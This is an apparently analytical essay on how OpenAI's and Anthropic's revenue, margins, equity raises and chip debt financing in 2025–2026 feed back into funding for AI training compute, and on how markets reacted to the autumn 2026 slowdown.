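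Since OpenAI's revenue rose while some of its prices fell steeply, use must have grown faster than revenue. We can't tell from the totals whether the new models or the new prices attracted those customers, because both arrived in the same quarter. The distinction matters for the revenue loop because a price cut can raise revenue without any advance in capability. If the extra customers come from a rival, the industry may end up with less to spend on training.

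OpenAI's run rate rose by 70 per cent during the third quarter, while Anthropic's hardly changed after July. This sign of customers moving between the labs doesn't appear in the quarterly results, in which both companies earned close to 50 per cent more than in the second quarter and Anthropic kept a little over three-fifths of their combined revenue. Assuming a run rate of about $70 billion for Anthropic, based on its average for August and September, the combined run rate was about $120 billion at the end of September, up from $105 billion in the summer. Even if that rise took two months, revenue growing at that pace would more than double in a year. Most of the new revenue was going to OpenAI.

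OpenAI's growth then stopped. Its run rate at the end of November was about 20 per cent below its internal target, which the Journal attributed at least partly to the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model. One early tester said he "genuinely hated" some aspects of it and recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, though he praised how OpenAI's software operates a computer. According to Landymore, insiders said that customers had not increased their spending. Forlini adds that Google's Neon model had been gaining share since late November on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models.

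It is too early to say whether demand for AI has weakened or customers have moved to other providers. OpenAI and Anthropic account for only about half of the generative AI market, which the research firm Exponential View estimates at nearly $200 billion a year, so their combined figures leave out customers who switch to Google or a Chinese model. Anthropic's fourth-quarter results will show whether it gained the business that OpenAI failed to gain.

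If customers did switch between labs, capability still affected revenue, but through how a lab's model compared with its rivals. A lab's revenue can grow very fast when its model moves slightly ahead and stop growing when it falls slightly behind, even if the model is better than last year's. Because one lab's gain partly reduces what another can spend on training, the revenue loop can be much stronger for a single lab than for the industry. The smaller, industry-wide effect is the better guide to how fast AI as a whole advances.

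### OpenAI's compute and its revenue

Friar's claim that compute limited OpenAI's revenue is based on three yearly compute figures: 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Dividing the run rates in the table above by these figures gives roughly $10 billion per gigawatt for each of the three years.

Allowing for a delay doesn't show whether compute drives revenue or revenue drives compute. If compute leads to sales a year later, the relevant ratio is each year's revenue to the previous year's compute, which was $30 billion per gigawatt for 2024 and $33 billion for 2025. If sales pay for compute a year later, the relevant ratio is each year's compute to the previous year's revenue, which was 0.30 and 0.32 gigawatts per billion dollars. Both ratios are almost constant, as they would be for any two quantities that triple every year, whatever the delay between them and whether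 or not either one causes the other.

Better models could also have raised both revenue and compute by attracting customers and investors at the same time, even if neither had much effect on the other. Part of the match arises because the gigawatt figures include the machines that serve customers, and a lab with three times as much use needs more of those machines in the same year.

A change in compute or revenue with a known cause would indicate which one drives the other. For example, if a storm delayed a new data centre by six months and OpenAI's revenue growth dipped for just those six months, that would be good evidence that compute limits revenue. If sales disappointed first and OpenAI then leased less capacity, the evidence would favour the view that revenue limits compute.

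The mechanism behind Friar's claim works as long as a lab can't serve everyone who wants to pay. A lab whose chips can handle 100 million requests a day when customers would pay for 130 million has to ration requests, perhaps by limiting each subscriber's use. Ten per cent more chips then bring in about 10 per cent more revenue from the same model, while a better model adds little revenue unless the lab raises its price. Once the lab can handle 130 million requests, extra chips add no revenue until demand rises. In the post that The Decoder covered, Altman described rationing on a larger scale, as a choice between using 10 gigawatts to look for a cure for cancer and using them to tutor every student on earth.

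Anthropic showed signs of being short of compute in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company took about $5 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which its prospectus says costs significantly more than capacity under multi-year deals. A company pays that premium when it can't wait, although some of the compute may have gone to research instead of customers. But Anthropic was also giving discounts that quarter, and a lab that is turning customers away has little reason to do that. Limited capacity may have held back some sales, but it probably doesn't fully explain the slowdown.

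A chip shortage is a poor explanation for OpenAI's situation that autumn. Its customers were not increasing their spending and its new model had disappointed some of them. More chips to serve that model would have done little about either problem.

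## How much of the revenue is left to pay for training?

Revenue has to cover several other costs before it can pay for training. The lab first pays for the inference that served the customer. If the customer bought the model through a cloud company such as Amazon, that company keeps a share of the sale. Salaries, advertising and offices come next. Whatever remains can pay for research compute, which is all the compute used to develop models, both in experiments and in final training runs.

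Gross margin is the percentage of revenue left after the direct costs of supplying the product, which for an AI lab are mostly inference. Operating margin is the percentage left after all the costs of running the business, including research, so a lab that put every spare dollar into training would have an operating margin of zero. A low operating margin can therefore mean either that little revenue is left after other costs or that the lab is spending the remainder on research.

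### Where the money went in 2025

The most detailed figures for OpenAI come from leaked audited accounts, which the Financial Times independently verified. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reported that OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of about $13 billion. The Financial Times's own totals, as relayed in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026), agree with these figures.

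For each dollar it earned, OpenAI spent 57 cents on what the accounts call cost of revenue, which gives a gross margin of 43 per cent, up from 28 per cent in 2024. It spent another 44 cents on sales and marketing and 12 cents on administration. That brought the total to $1.13, more than it earned, before it paid for any research. Research and development cost another $1.47 per dollar of revenue, for an operating margin of about minus 160 per cent.

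OpenAI's $19.18 billion research expense includes both salaries and compute. Of this, $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, which Zitron thinks was most likely the cost of training models. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* points out that Microsoft also received about 81 per cent of the cost of revenue and about half of OpenAI's total spending. Microsoft is both OpenAI's largest compute supplier and one of its shareholders.

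Anthropic's breakdown for 2025 is less certain, because Epoch AI pieced it together from reports in The Information. In December 2025 Anthropic's optimistic projection was a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, which implies expenses of $9.7 billion. The Information also reported that training cost $4.1 billion, which Epoch AI treats as research compute. A reported gross margin of 40 per cent implies that inference cost the other 60 per cent of revenue, or $2.7 billion. The remaining $2.9 billion covers staff and everything else.

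The prospectus allows a partial check of Epoch AI's estimate. Anthropic spent $4.4 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2025, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra. Tully's fourth-quarter ratio of revenue to compute implies about $3 billion more, for a total of roughly $7.4 billion for the year. Epoch AI's two compute items add up to $6.8 billion, which is about 8 per cent too low but close for an estimate based on press reports. Its split between research and inference could still be further off.

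Smaller labs have even less left over. Epoch AI took its figures for two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, from the detailed accounts they had to publish when they listed their shares in January 2026. In the first three quarters of 2025, MiniMax earned $53 million and spent $38 million on inference and $142 million on research compute. Its revenue after inference, before salaries, was $15 million, enough to cover only about a tenth of the research compute. The proportion at Z.ai was about the same. A small lab can't cut its research in proportion to its sales if it wants to keep up with much larger rivals.

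### The partner's share

Anthropic's gross margin makes its sales through cloud companies look more profitable than they are. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic records the cloud company's cut under sales and marketing, so gross margin does not deduct it. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic pays for the compute behind these sales as well as the cloud company's cut. At least before 2026, OpenAI recorded a 20 per cent share of such sales and did not pay for the compute.

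Suppose a customer spends $100 through a cloud company, the inference costs $40, and Anthropic's partner takes $20. Anthropic reports $100 of revenue and a gross margin of 60 per cent, and has $40 left for research after paying its partner. Under OpenAI's arrangement, the lab reports $20 of revenue and a gross margin of 100 per cent, but has only $20 left for research, half as much as Anthropic.

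### What changed in 2026

In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue. By the second quarter of 2026, that had fallen to 48 cents, according to Parekh. Over the year to that quarter, its revenue grew 1,368 per cent and its compute costs 300 per cent.

A lab trains a model once and can then sell it to any number of customers. Inference costs rise with use, but the cost of the training run stays the same, so a lab whose sales grow quickly can pay for its research with a much smaller share of its revenue. Anthropic has done this even as its compute spending has grown about fourfold a year by one estimate, compared with threefold at OpenAI (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*).

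The table shows Anthropic's first three quarters of 2026, in billions of dollars except for the compute cost per dollar of revenue. The first-quarter compute and operating figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per dollar of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | 3.4 | $0.72 | −1.7 |
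| Second | 11.6 | 5.6 | $0.48 | +1.0 |
| Third | 17.0 | 9.9 | $0.58 | −0.6 |

The trend reversed in the third quarter. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion and compute costs by $4.3 billion, or about 80 cents for each additional dollar of revenue. Compute taken under short-term commitments accounted for $5.0 billion, half of Anthropic's compute bill for the quarter. The published figures don't show whether most of the additional compute went into research, in which case revenue was financing more model development, or served customers, in which case each sale was leaving less for research.

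Anthropic prefers an adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay and non-cash donations. Bloomberg first reported this margin as 11 per cent for the third quarter, a figure that *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) repeated. Nolan reported that the amended prospectus of 2 November put it at 15 per cent, down from 19 per cent in the second quarter. Adjusted profit still rose between the two quarters, from about $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion.

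The adjustment helps show how much cash a lab has for training, but it makes the business look more profitable than it is. Staff who accept shares instead of cash are paid by the existing shareholders, whose stakes shrink. To that extent, outside money is still financing the lab.

Cash flow followed a similar pattern to the adjusted profit. In the first nine months of 2025, Anthropic's operations used $2 billion of cash, according to Sacra. In the first nine months of 2026, they brought in $6.6 billion, including the $3.9 billion from the first half, after covering most of the compute bill.

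### Why the net losses are so large

Over the same nine months, Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion, nearly all of it from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments. A convertible note is a loan that turns into shares. Suppose an investor lends a lab $1 billion through a note that will convert into shares worth $1 billion at today's price. If the share price then quadruples, the lab owes the investor shares worth $4 billion and records a $3 billion loss, though it hasn't paid any money out. The investor has gained at the expense of the existing shareholders, who will own a smaller part of the company when the note converts.

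EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reported that these revaluations accounted for $72.4 billion of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of 2026. Similar accounting for agreements to sell notes added $8.8 billion, according to Parekh. The operating loss was only $0.7 billion. In the third quarter, revaluations made up $21.9 billion of a $23.3 billion net loss.

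According to Cape Fear Advisors, the issuer records the investor's gain as a charge. Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic's convertible notes. In the first quarter of 2026, it recorded a gain of $12.3 billion, mainly on its Anthropic shares.

OpenAI's losses need the same correction. Its net loss attributable to the company rose almost eightfold in 2025, to $38.5 billion, but its operating loss rose only 2.4-fold, to $20.9 billion. Most of the net loss, before OpenAI assigned part of it to other owners, came from a $41.6 billion revaluation, which would have been smaller if investors had valued the company less. The operating loss was still much larger than OpenAI's revenue, so the company did need outside money, but the net loss greatly exaggerates how much.

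### How much research compute could sales have covered?

Suppose a lab had received no outside money and had to pay all its other costs before buying research compute. The share of its research compute that sales could have covered is

$$\text{share covered} = \frac{\text{revenue} - \text{inference} - \text{all other costs}}{\text{research compute}}$$

where the other costs exclude research compute itself. If the top of the fraction is negative, sales covered none of it. The calculation assumes that the lab would have made the same sales with the same costs, although investors' money paid for some of the models it was selling.

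The inputs for Anthropic in 2025 are Epoch AI's estimates. Those for OpenAI come from the leaked accounts, with the whole cost of revenue counted as inference and the research payments to Microsoft counted as research compute. The latest figures for Anthropic cover January to September 2026. Kahn puts the cost of serving customers in the first half at $2.4 billion, about 27 per cent of that half's compute bill. The calculation assumes the same percentage for all nine months and counts the rest of the compute as research. OpenAI hasn't published accounts for 2026. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

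| | Anthropic, 2025 | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, January–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.5 | 13.1 | 33.2 |
| Inference | 2.7 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| Partners, staff, selling and other costs | 2.9 | 15.9 | 15.7 |
| Left for research compute | −1.1 | −10.3 | 12.5 |
| Research compute | 4.1 | 10.6 | 13.8 |
| Share covered by sales | 0% | 0% | 91% |

On this basis, neither lab's 2025 sales could have paid for any of its research compute. OpenAI's operating loss was larger than its entire research expense, so for OpenAI this holds regardless of how much of that expense was compute.

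The figure of 91 per cent for Anthropic in 2026 depends on more assumptions, but changing them would not alter it much. The least certain is the split of compute between inference and research. Kahn's figure implies a gross margin of about 85 per cent in the first half, before the cloud partners' cut, compared with 40 per cent in 2025, though the two margins may well measure different things. Yet if half of the compute had served customers, sales would still have covered 87 per cent of the research compute, because the operating loss of $1.3 billion over the nine months was small compared with any plausible research bill.

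The treatment of non-cash costs matters more. Without the third quarter's $2.0 billion of donation charges, sales would have covered about 105 per cent of costs. On Anthropic's adjusted figures, which also exclude pay in shares, they would have covered about 130 per cent. The positive cash flow of $6.6 billion also points to full coverage. Some of that cash was probably interest on money from investors, but even 4 per cent a year on $130 billion for the whole nine months would have brought in only $3.9 billion.

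Sales helped fund training in 2025 even though coverage was zero. At both labs, an extra dollar of revenue left roughly 40 cents after inference, because most salaries don't rise when a lab makes one more sale. Any partner's cut and the cost of winning the customer came out of that 40 cents. Without its $4.5 billion of sales and the inference behind them, Anthropic would have needed about $1.8 billion more from investors to do the same research, or would have had to cut its research compute by up to 44 per cent. The effect of an extra dollar matters more than the average for the elasticities in the revenue loop.

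Anthropic's high coverage may not last. Commitments of $69.8 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure, fall due in the 12 months after September 2026. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annual revenue run rate had reached $80 billion by the end of October. At that rate, those commitments alone would take 87 cents of each dollar of revenue, compared with the 57 cents that compute took over the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic needs its revenue to keep growing fast if it is to keep paying for its research out of sales.

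### Customers and training runs compete for the same chips

Labs with enough money can still run short of chips, because they often have to buy compute before they know how much customers will want. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic had bought too little. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported in April that paying customers were running into outages and usage limits. When Anthropic capped use during peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own limits. A source told Axios that Anthropic also scheduled training around peak hours to reduce costs.

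Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips that can be used either to serve customers or for research. Customers need 80,000 of them during the 12 busiest hours of the day and 40,000 during the other 12, which leaves an average of 40,000 for research. If customers' use then grows by 25 per cent, they need 100,000 chips at busy times and 50,000 at quiet ones. The average left for research falls by more than a third, to 25,000, even though the lab is earning more.

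Usage limits protect some of that research. If the lab in the example caps customer use at 80,000 chips at busy times, an average of 35,000 remain for research, but the lab loses sales and may lose customers to a rival with spare chips. Shifting research to quiet hours makes fuller use of the same chips without turning customers away. This suits small experiments better than a large training run, which needs many chips working together for weeks and would lose time whenever the lab reassigned them.

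Some inference competes less directly with research. Epoch AI notes that when a cloud company runs a lab's model for its own customers, the lab may not control the chips and so may be unable to move them to research. Growth in these sales doesn't immediately take chips from the lab's researchers, but a decline wouldn't give them any more.

A lab can also rent more chips at short notice, as Anthropic did in the third quarter, but then each dollar buys less compute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much in advance, which could bankrupt the company if demand fell short. Axios reported that he would rather lose some customers in the short term than take that risk.

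More customers can mean less compute for research until new capacity arrives, which can take a long time if the data centre hasn't been built yet. Weak sales can at first free up compute for research, because a lab can use the chips it leased for customers it didn't get, as long as it can still pay the lease.

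## Does revenue persuade investors and lenders to pay for more compute?

The more money a lab has from investors, the longer it can keep leasing chips while sales are weak. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion when it filed its prospectus in October 2026. Most of that money had arrived in the first half of the year, while revenue was surging. The timing is consistent with sales attracting capital, though investors may have been responding to the better models themselves.

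### What investors paid for the labs' shares

In February 2026 Anthropic raised $30 billion by selling new shares at a valuation of $380 billion, which gave the new investors about 8 per cent of the company. At the $1.5 trillion valuation of its public offering in November, it could have raised the same amount by selling 2 per cent. If higher revenue raises the price that investors will pay for shares, it makes capital cheaper for a lab's existing owners.

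The table sets four share sales of 2026 beside the lab's run rate at the time.

| Share sale | Amount raised | Valuation | Run rate | Valuation per dollar of run rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | $30 billion | $380 billion | about $15 billion | $25 |
| Anthropic, May | $65 billion | $965 billion | over $47 billion | $20 |
| Anthropic, November | $117.6 billion | $1.5 trillion | about $80 billion | $19 |
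| OpenAI, November | $11 billion | $1.25 trillion | about $50 billion | $25 |

The February run rate is an estimate that assumes steady percentage growth from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April, the figure the market research firm IDC gives in *Do AI Markets Face a Circular Financing Problem?* (2026). The $80 billion is Sacra's estimate for the end of October.

Anthropic (2026) priced its public offering at $83 a share on 18 November, above the range it had proposed (Oreskovic, 2026). When the sale closed on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) reported gross proceeds of $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold. Seven suppliers bought another $26.0 billion of shares directly from Anthropic at the same price. Unless the company has spent heavily on assets since June, it now holds close to $250 billion, about three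 and a half times the commitments that fall due in the year after September.

Between February and November, Anthropic's revenue run rate rose a little more than fivefold and its valuation fourfold, so each 1 per cent rise in revenue went with a rise of about 0.8 per cent in valuation. The company sold 7 or 8 per cent of itself in each of three share sales, so the cash it raised grew about as fast as its valuation. Outside funding that grows slightly more slowly than revenue lowers the loop gain a little. But this evidence comes from only three sales by one company, and investors were reacting to everything they knew about Anthropic, not only its revenue.

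OpenAI's fundraising doesn't follow the same pattern. It raised $122 billion in March 2026, when its run rate was a little over $25 billion. Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* that it received $11 billion on 6 November and could raise up to $9 billion more in the same round. Its revenue had roughly doubled since March, but the new round was about five-sixths smaller, even with the extra $9 billion. The size of a round also depends on how much cash a lab needs and when it expects to raise more (OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027), so valuation is the better sign of investors' confidence.

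Investors seem to have paid more per dollar of revenue for OpenAI than for Anthropic, but only because the two companies account for partner sales differently. By Anthropic's method, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $70 billion, or $18 of valuation per dollar of revenue.

The research firm PitchBook (2026) compares revenue with capital instead, and calculates that Anthropic had 37 cents of run-rate revenue for each dollar of capital, while OpenAI had 16 cents. This counts capital still in the bank as if it had been used. Anthropic had used up only about $10 billion of investors' money, so the ratio greatly understates its revenue per dollar used.

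### How lenders paid for Anthropic's chips

A shareholder can accept a fair chance of losing everything if the shares might rise tenfold, but a lender who charges 6 per cent a year can't, because the loan will never earn more than that. Lenders therefore need good evidence that a borrower will keep paying for years, and AI labs have short track records.

Epoch AI's case study of Anthropic's $50 billion building plan traces how the company got around this. The larger part of the debt, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips:

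1. Anthropic signs a five-year lease for the chips.
2. Lenders, led by funds that the investment firm Apollo manages, commit $34.5 billion to AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this deal.
3. As racks of chips arrive, the company draws the money in about 16 instalments, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic.
4. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and gradually repay the debt.
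5. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. It then makes up much of what the lenders are still owed.

The instalments keep the debt roughly in line with the value of the chips, which the lenders can claim after a default. Using a separate company also means that the lenders need to examine only one lease and one set of racks, and that Broadcom knows the most it could have to pay, reportedly $29 billion.

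The lenders fall into three groups, or tranches. Two are senior, so they are repaid before anyone else, and Broadcom's promise covers both. One senior tranche of $6 billion pays 1 percentage point more than US government bonds, and the other, of $24 billion, pays 5.75 per cent. The junior tranche of $4.5 billion has no support from Broadcom and pays 8.5 per cent.

If Anthropic defaulted while the full $34.5 billion was outstanding and the racks sold for $15 billion, the senior lenders would take all the proceeds, Broadcom would pay them the other $15 billion they were owed, and the junior lenders would lose everything. If the racks sold for $32 billion instead, the senior lenders would get their full $30 billion, the junior lenders would get $2 billion, and Broadcom would pay nothing.

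The gap of 2.75 percentage points between 5.75 and 8.5 per cent, or $660 million a year on $24 billion, is an upper bound on what Broadcom's promise is worth to the senior lenders. Even without the promise, they would have accepted less interest than the junior lenders because they are repaid first. In the $32 billion example, that alone was enough to protect them.

This bound applies to the interest rate, not the amount lent. Lenders put up $4.5 billion without support, but nobody knows whether they would have put up $34.5 billion on the same basis, at 8.5 per cent or any other rate. Broadcom's promise may have done more to increase the size of the loan than to reduce the interest on it.

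Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres for the chips, with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents the finished buildings, and Anthropic rents from Fluidstack. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google covers part of the lenders' losses.

At Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, the developer TeraWulf borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75 per cent. Google can pay missed rent and take over the lease there, or fund a payment towards the debt. In return, it received rights to buy TeraWulf shares. Its support begins only when the lease does, so until then the lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish the buildings. Although a large supplier backs both this loan and the senior chip debt, the loan's interest rate is 2 percentage points higher, probably largely because of that risk.

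### What the lenders relied on

Lenders arranged much of this debt before Anthropic's revenue surged. Repaying the chip debt in equal instalments over five years would take about $8 billion a year. That was nearly all of Anthropic's annualized revenue when it announced the plan. The repayments would have left little for buildings, electricity or staff, so nobody would have lent that much on the basis of past sales.

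The lenders must have relied on some mix of future sales, the suppliers' credit and the resale value of the chips. The junior tranche shows how much they would lend without Broadcom's credit. It is 13 per cent of the chip debt, or about half a year of revenue at the late-2025 run rate. Even the junior lenders have a claim on the racks, though it ranks last.

Future revenue still matters when a supplier supports the financing, but the supplier now has to judge it instead of the lender. A senior lender mainly has to believe that Broadcom will be able to pay, which leaves Broadcom to judge whether Anthropic will have customers. Suppliers may know more about demand for compute than a pension fund does, but they also have a reason to be optimistic because they profit from each sale.

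Epoch AI concludes that a lack of financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. The case supports this for a lab whose sales are growing very fast and whose suppliers will share the risk, but the arrangement may be harder to finance at a larger scale. Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone want to use it for more than 20 gigawatts of chips by 2028. At the price of the first deal, that would require well over $600 billion of debt. If Broadcom covered the same proportion, its promises would exceed $500 billion before any repayments, and lenders would have to ask whether Broadcom could pay.

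### Suppliers that finance their customers

A supplier that promises to cover losses pays only if the customer fails. Some suppliers go further and buy their customers' shares, which IDC calls circular financing. If a chip maker buys $10 billion of a lab's shares and the lab spends the money on that company's chips, the chip maker reports $10 billion of sales and the lab reports a large new investment. Both may look more valuable even though nobody outside them has bought anything.

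The chip maker can profit from this arrangement. If the chips cost $3 billion to make, it has in effect bought $10 billion of shares for $3 billion, which amounts to giving the customer a large discount in exchange for part ownership. The advantage disappears if another customer would have paid cash for the same chips.

Many suppliers to AI companies also invest in them. IDC lists a $30 billion commitment by Nvidia, then OpenAI's main supplier of AI chips, to a $110 billion OpenAI financing in February 2026. Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, which accounts for about 45 per cent of Microsoft's more than $600 billion in contracted future sales. Cape Fear Advisors noted that close to half of OpenAI's costs in 2025 were payments to Microsoft. Anthropic's suppliers provided 22 per cent of the new money it received in November. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD, Micron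 and the chip manufacturer TSMC all invested. They received non-voting shares, a class that according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) belongs mainly to "strategic business partners".

The objection is that investment and revenue inflate each other. Suppliers invest in their customers, who use the money to place orders with them. Those orders raise the suppliers' sales and share prices, which seems to justify more investment. IDC thinks it is nearly impossible for outsiders to separate these flows from ordinary demand, because none of the companies has a reason to publish the breakdown.

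Money that a lab raises by selling shares does not count as its revenue. If a chip maker buys shares in a lab and the lab spends the money on chips, only the chip maker's revenue grows. A lab earns revenue when customers pay to use its models, and most of those customers have no stake in the lab. IDC makes a similar point about business software, where finance directors renew contracts using their companies' own budgets. Circular financing is therefore a better reason to doubt Nvidia's growth as a measure of demand than to doubt Anthropic's.

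A lab's revenue sometimes depends on investors. A cloud company that owns part of a lab may also buy its models for its own products. A start-up may pay for the models with venture capital, in which case the lab's revenue depends indirectly on investors' enthusiasm for AI. A lab can also use investors' money to sell below cost, which increases use and revenue until the money runs out.

To tell outside demand from circular money, one would want to know who the customers are, where their income comes from, and whether they renew at full price. A hospital that pays for Claude out of its patients' fees and renews after the discount ends is good evidence of demand. The labs don't publish this breakdown, but cash flow is a partial substitute. Anthropic's operations have brought in cash in 2026 even after most of its compute costs, and that cash can't have come from selling shares. OpenAI failed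 the same test in 2025 because its operating loss exceeded its revenue.

Even real demand may not last. In IDC's surveys, few organisations report measurable financial results from their AI projects, although many see individual employees getting more done. Some of their spending probably comes from budgets for experiments, which finance directors can cut.

### When growth slowed

If rising revenue persuades investors to invest more, disappointing revenue should make them invest less. The autumn of 2026 is a test of this. On 8 October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion, and on 14 October Anthropic's third-quarter slowdown became public. OpenAI's run rate then stalled, but this became public only in December. For most of that autumn, outside investors were therefore reacting to the October news, although OpenAI's own backers may have known more.

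The labs' valuations held up well. Prediction markets marked Anthropic down by only about 4 per cent on its results, according to Mowshowitz, who thinks traders already knew about the slowdown. Deutscher reports that early in November several of Anthropic's investors considered a $1.5 trillion valuation unrealistic, and one proposed something closer to $1 trillion. Anthropic got the $1.5 trillion anyway, 55 per cent more than in May. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) notes that this was less than the $2 trillion some had expected earlier.

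OpenAI's latest plan is to raise at most $20 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation, both less than it sought in September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Its decision to wait until 2027 for a public offering is weaker evidence, because Altman had ruled out 2026 on 15 September, before the bad news.

Investors were much harder on the companies that borrow to build data centres and rent out the chips. People in the industry call the newer ones neoclouds, and CoreWeave is the best known. On 8 October, CoreWeave's shares fell 8 per cent, Oracle's 5.5 per cent and Nvidia's 2.9 per cent (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). Shares in cloud software companies barely moved that day (Moadel, 2026, *CoreWeave Sinks 7% as Financed AI Buildout Names Sell Off*). Investors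 evidently singled out companies that had borrowed to build.

The earlier, higher run rate for OpenAI probably counted partner sales by Anthropic's method, so OpenAI may not have sold any less than people had believed. If so, a difference in accounting was enough to reduce the value of a company that rents chips to OpenAI by 8 per cent. Investors in these companies seem to follow the labs' revenue closely without always checking how the labs count it.

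CoreWeave's shares fell another 15.5 per cent on 14 October. Deutscher (2026), in *Shares of Oracle, neoclouds drop on CoreWeave debt concerns*, attributes the fall to a chart that spread on social media, which showed that the yield on one of CoreWeave's bonds had briefly passed 15 per cent. A bond's yield rises when its price falls, so investors were selling. CoreWeave had $50 billion of obligations and $104 billion of expected revenue from signed contracts, much of it from Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. Its chief executive told staff that the contracts more than covered the debt. Anthropic presented its third-quarter figures to investors on the same day, so no one can cleanly separate the effect of the chart from that of the slowdown.

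Thoelcke's *AI Cloud Crash Puts CoreWeave and Nebius on Sale* (2026) reports that CoreWeave lost 49.9 per cent of its value between 6 October and 6 November, and its rival Nebius 47.7 per cent. Investors sold heavily on 5 November, after the US midterm elections brought in state governors who had promised to block data centres, so part of the fall was unrelated to AI revenue. Thoelcke's percentages imply that CoreWeave's share price fell from about $92 to $61 by 29 October and then to $46, which means about two-thirds of its fall came before election week.

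Lenders also became more demanding, but they had started earlier. The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets* reported that in September the developer CleanSpark had to make large concessions to borrow for a data centre that Meta will use. According to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (2026), CleanSpark sold $2.3 billion of bonds at 98.5 cents on the dollar, with interest of 7.875 per cent. All four high-yield data-centre bonds issued since July had sold at a discount, compared with three of the previous ten. Three large banks had also become more selective about project loans. None of this can have been a response to revenue figures that came out in October.

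Conditions then got worse for weaker borrowers. *Volta’s $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check* (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026) reports that lenders wanted high interest and a clause about credit ratings for a $5 billion loan to a Norwegian project that Anthropic backs. In November the data-centre operator QTS cut a planned debt sale from about $800 million to $300 million because it refused to pay more, according to *QTS Cuts Its AI Debt Sale By About 60%* (Ad Valorem, 2026), an AI-generated summary of Bloomberg's reporting. According to the same summary, some investors held back because they already owned a lot of QTS debt.

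Investors also began to worry about the suppliers that back other companies' loans. In late October the cost of insuring against a default by Broadcom, Oracle or SpaceX rose sharply, to levels more typical of risky borrowers, according to the Chinese news site JRJ (2026). Broadcom's promise to cover Anthropic's lenders is also worth less if Broadcom itself looks less safe. Large technology companies still raised tens of billions of dollars that same week. In November Oracle raised $20 billion and said that its OpenAI contract was now fully funded (Dina, 2026).

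### How much of this was interest rates?

The interest rate on a company's loan is the yield on government bonds plus a spread for the risk that the company won't repay. Government yields were rising before the October news. Choe (2026), in *Rising bond yields rattle markets worldwide and overshadow hopes for AI stocks*, attributed the rise to inflation, oil above $100 a barrel, a solid economy and heavy government borrowing. Higher yields hurt any company with large debts, regardless of demand from its customers. Blodget blamed both interest rates and Anthropic's slower growth for the fall in neocloud shares.

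However, yields fell during the worst weeks. In the week to 16 October, the yield on ten-year US government bonds dropped from 5.24 to 5.09 per cent while the Nasdaq-100 share index lost 5.5 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *10-Year Treasury Yield Falls 15 Basis Points as Nasdaq-100 Slides 5.5%* (2026). CoreWeave's shares fell 25.2 per cent that week, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Shares Fall 0.4% as Nasdaq Climbs After AI Selloff* (2026). On 22 October, the yield fell another 0.19 percentage points to 4.95 per cent, and the broader Nasdaq index lost 2.6 per cent.

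CoreWeave's shares should have risen in those weeks if government yields had been driving them, so something else was pushing them down. Doubt about AI may not have been the only cause. Fund managers quoted in MarketWatch's *Treasury yields see extreme plunge. Why investors are ducking for cover* (2026) also mentioned the Middle East, France's problems and investors taking profits after a very good year.

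Spreads are a more direct measure because they exclude the government yield. By late September, the spread on hyperscalers' bonds had risen by about 0.25 percentage points over the year, compared with 0.04 for similar companies, according to Wallstreetcn. Roughly 0.2 points of the rise were therefore specific to hyperscalers, most likely because they were borrowing so much, nearly $160 billion by then. For CoreWeave, a 15 per cent yield was about 10 points above the government's, so even a full-point rise in government yields would account for only a small part of its borrowing cost.

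The two effects are partly connected. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the US Federal Reserve, said in September that bond sales by large technology companies were one reason government bond yields were higher. To that extent, the AI boom was raising interest rates for all borrowers, including AI companies.

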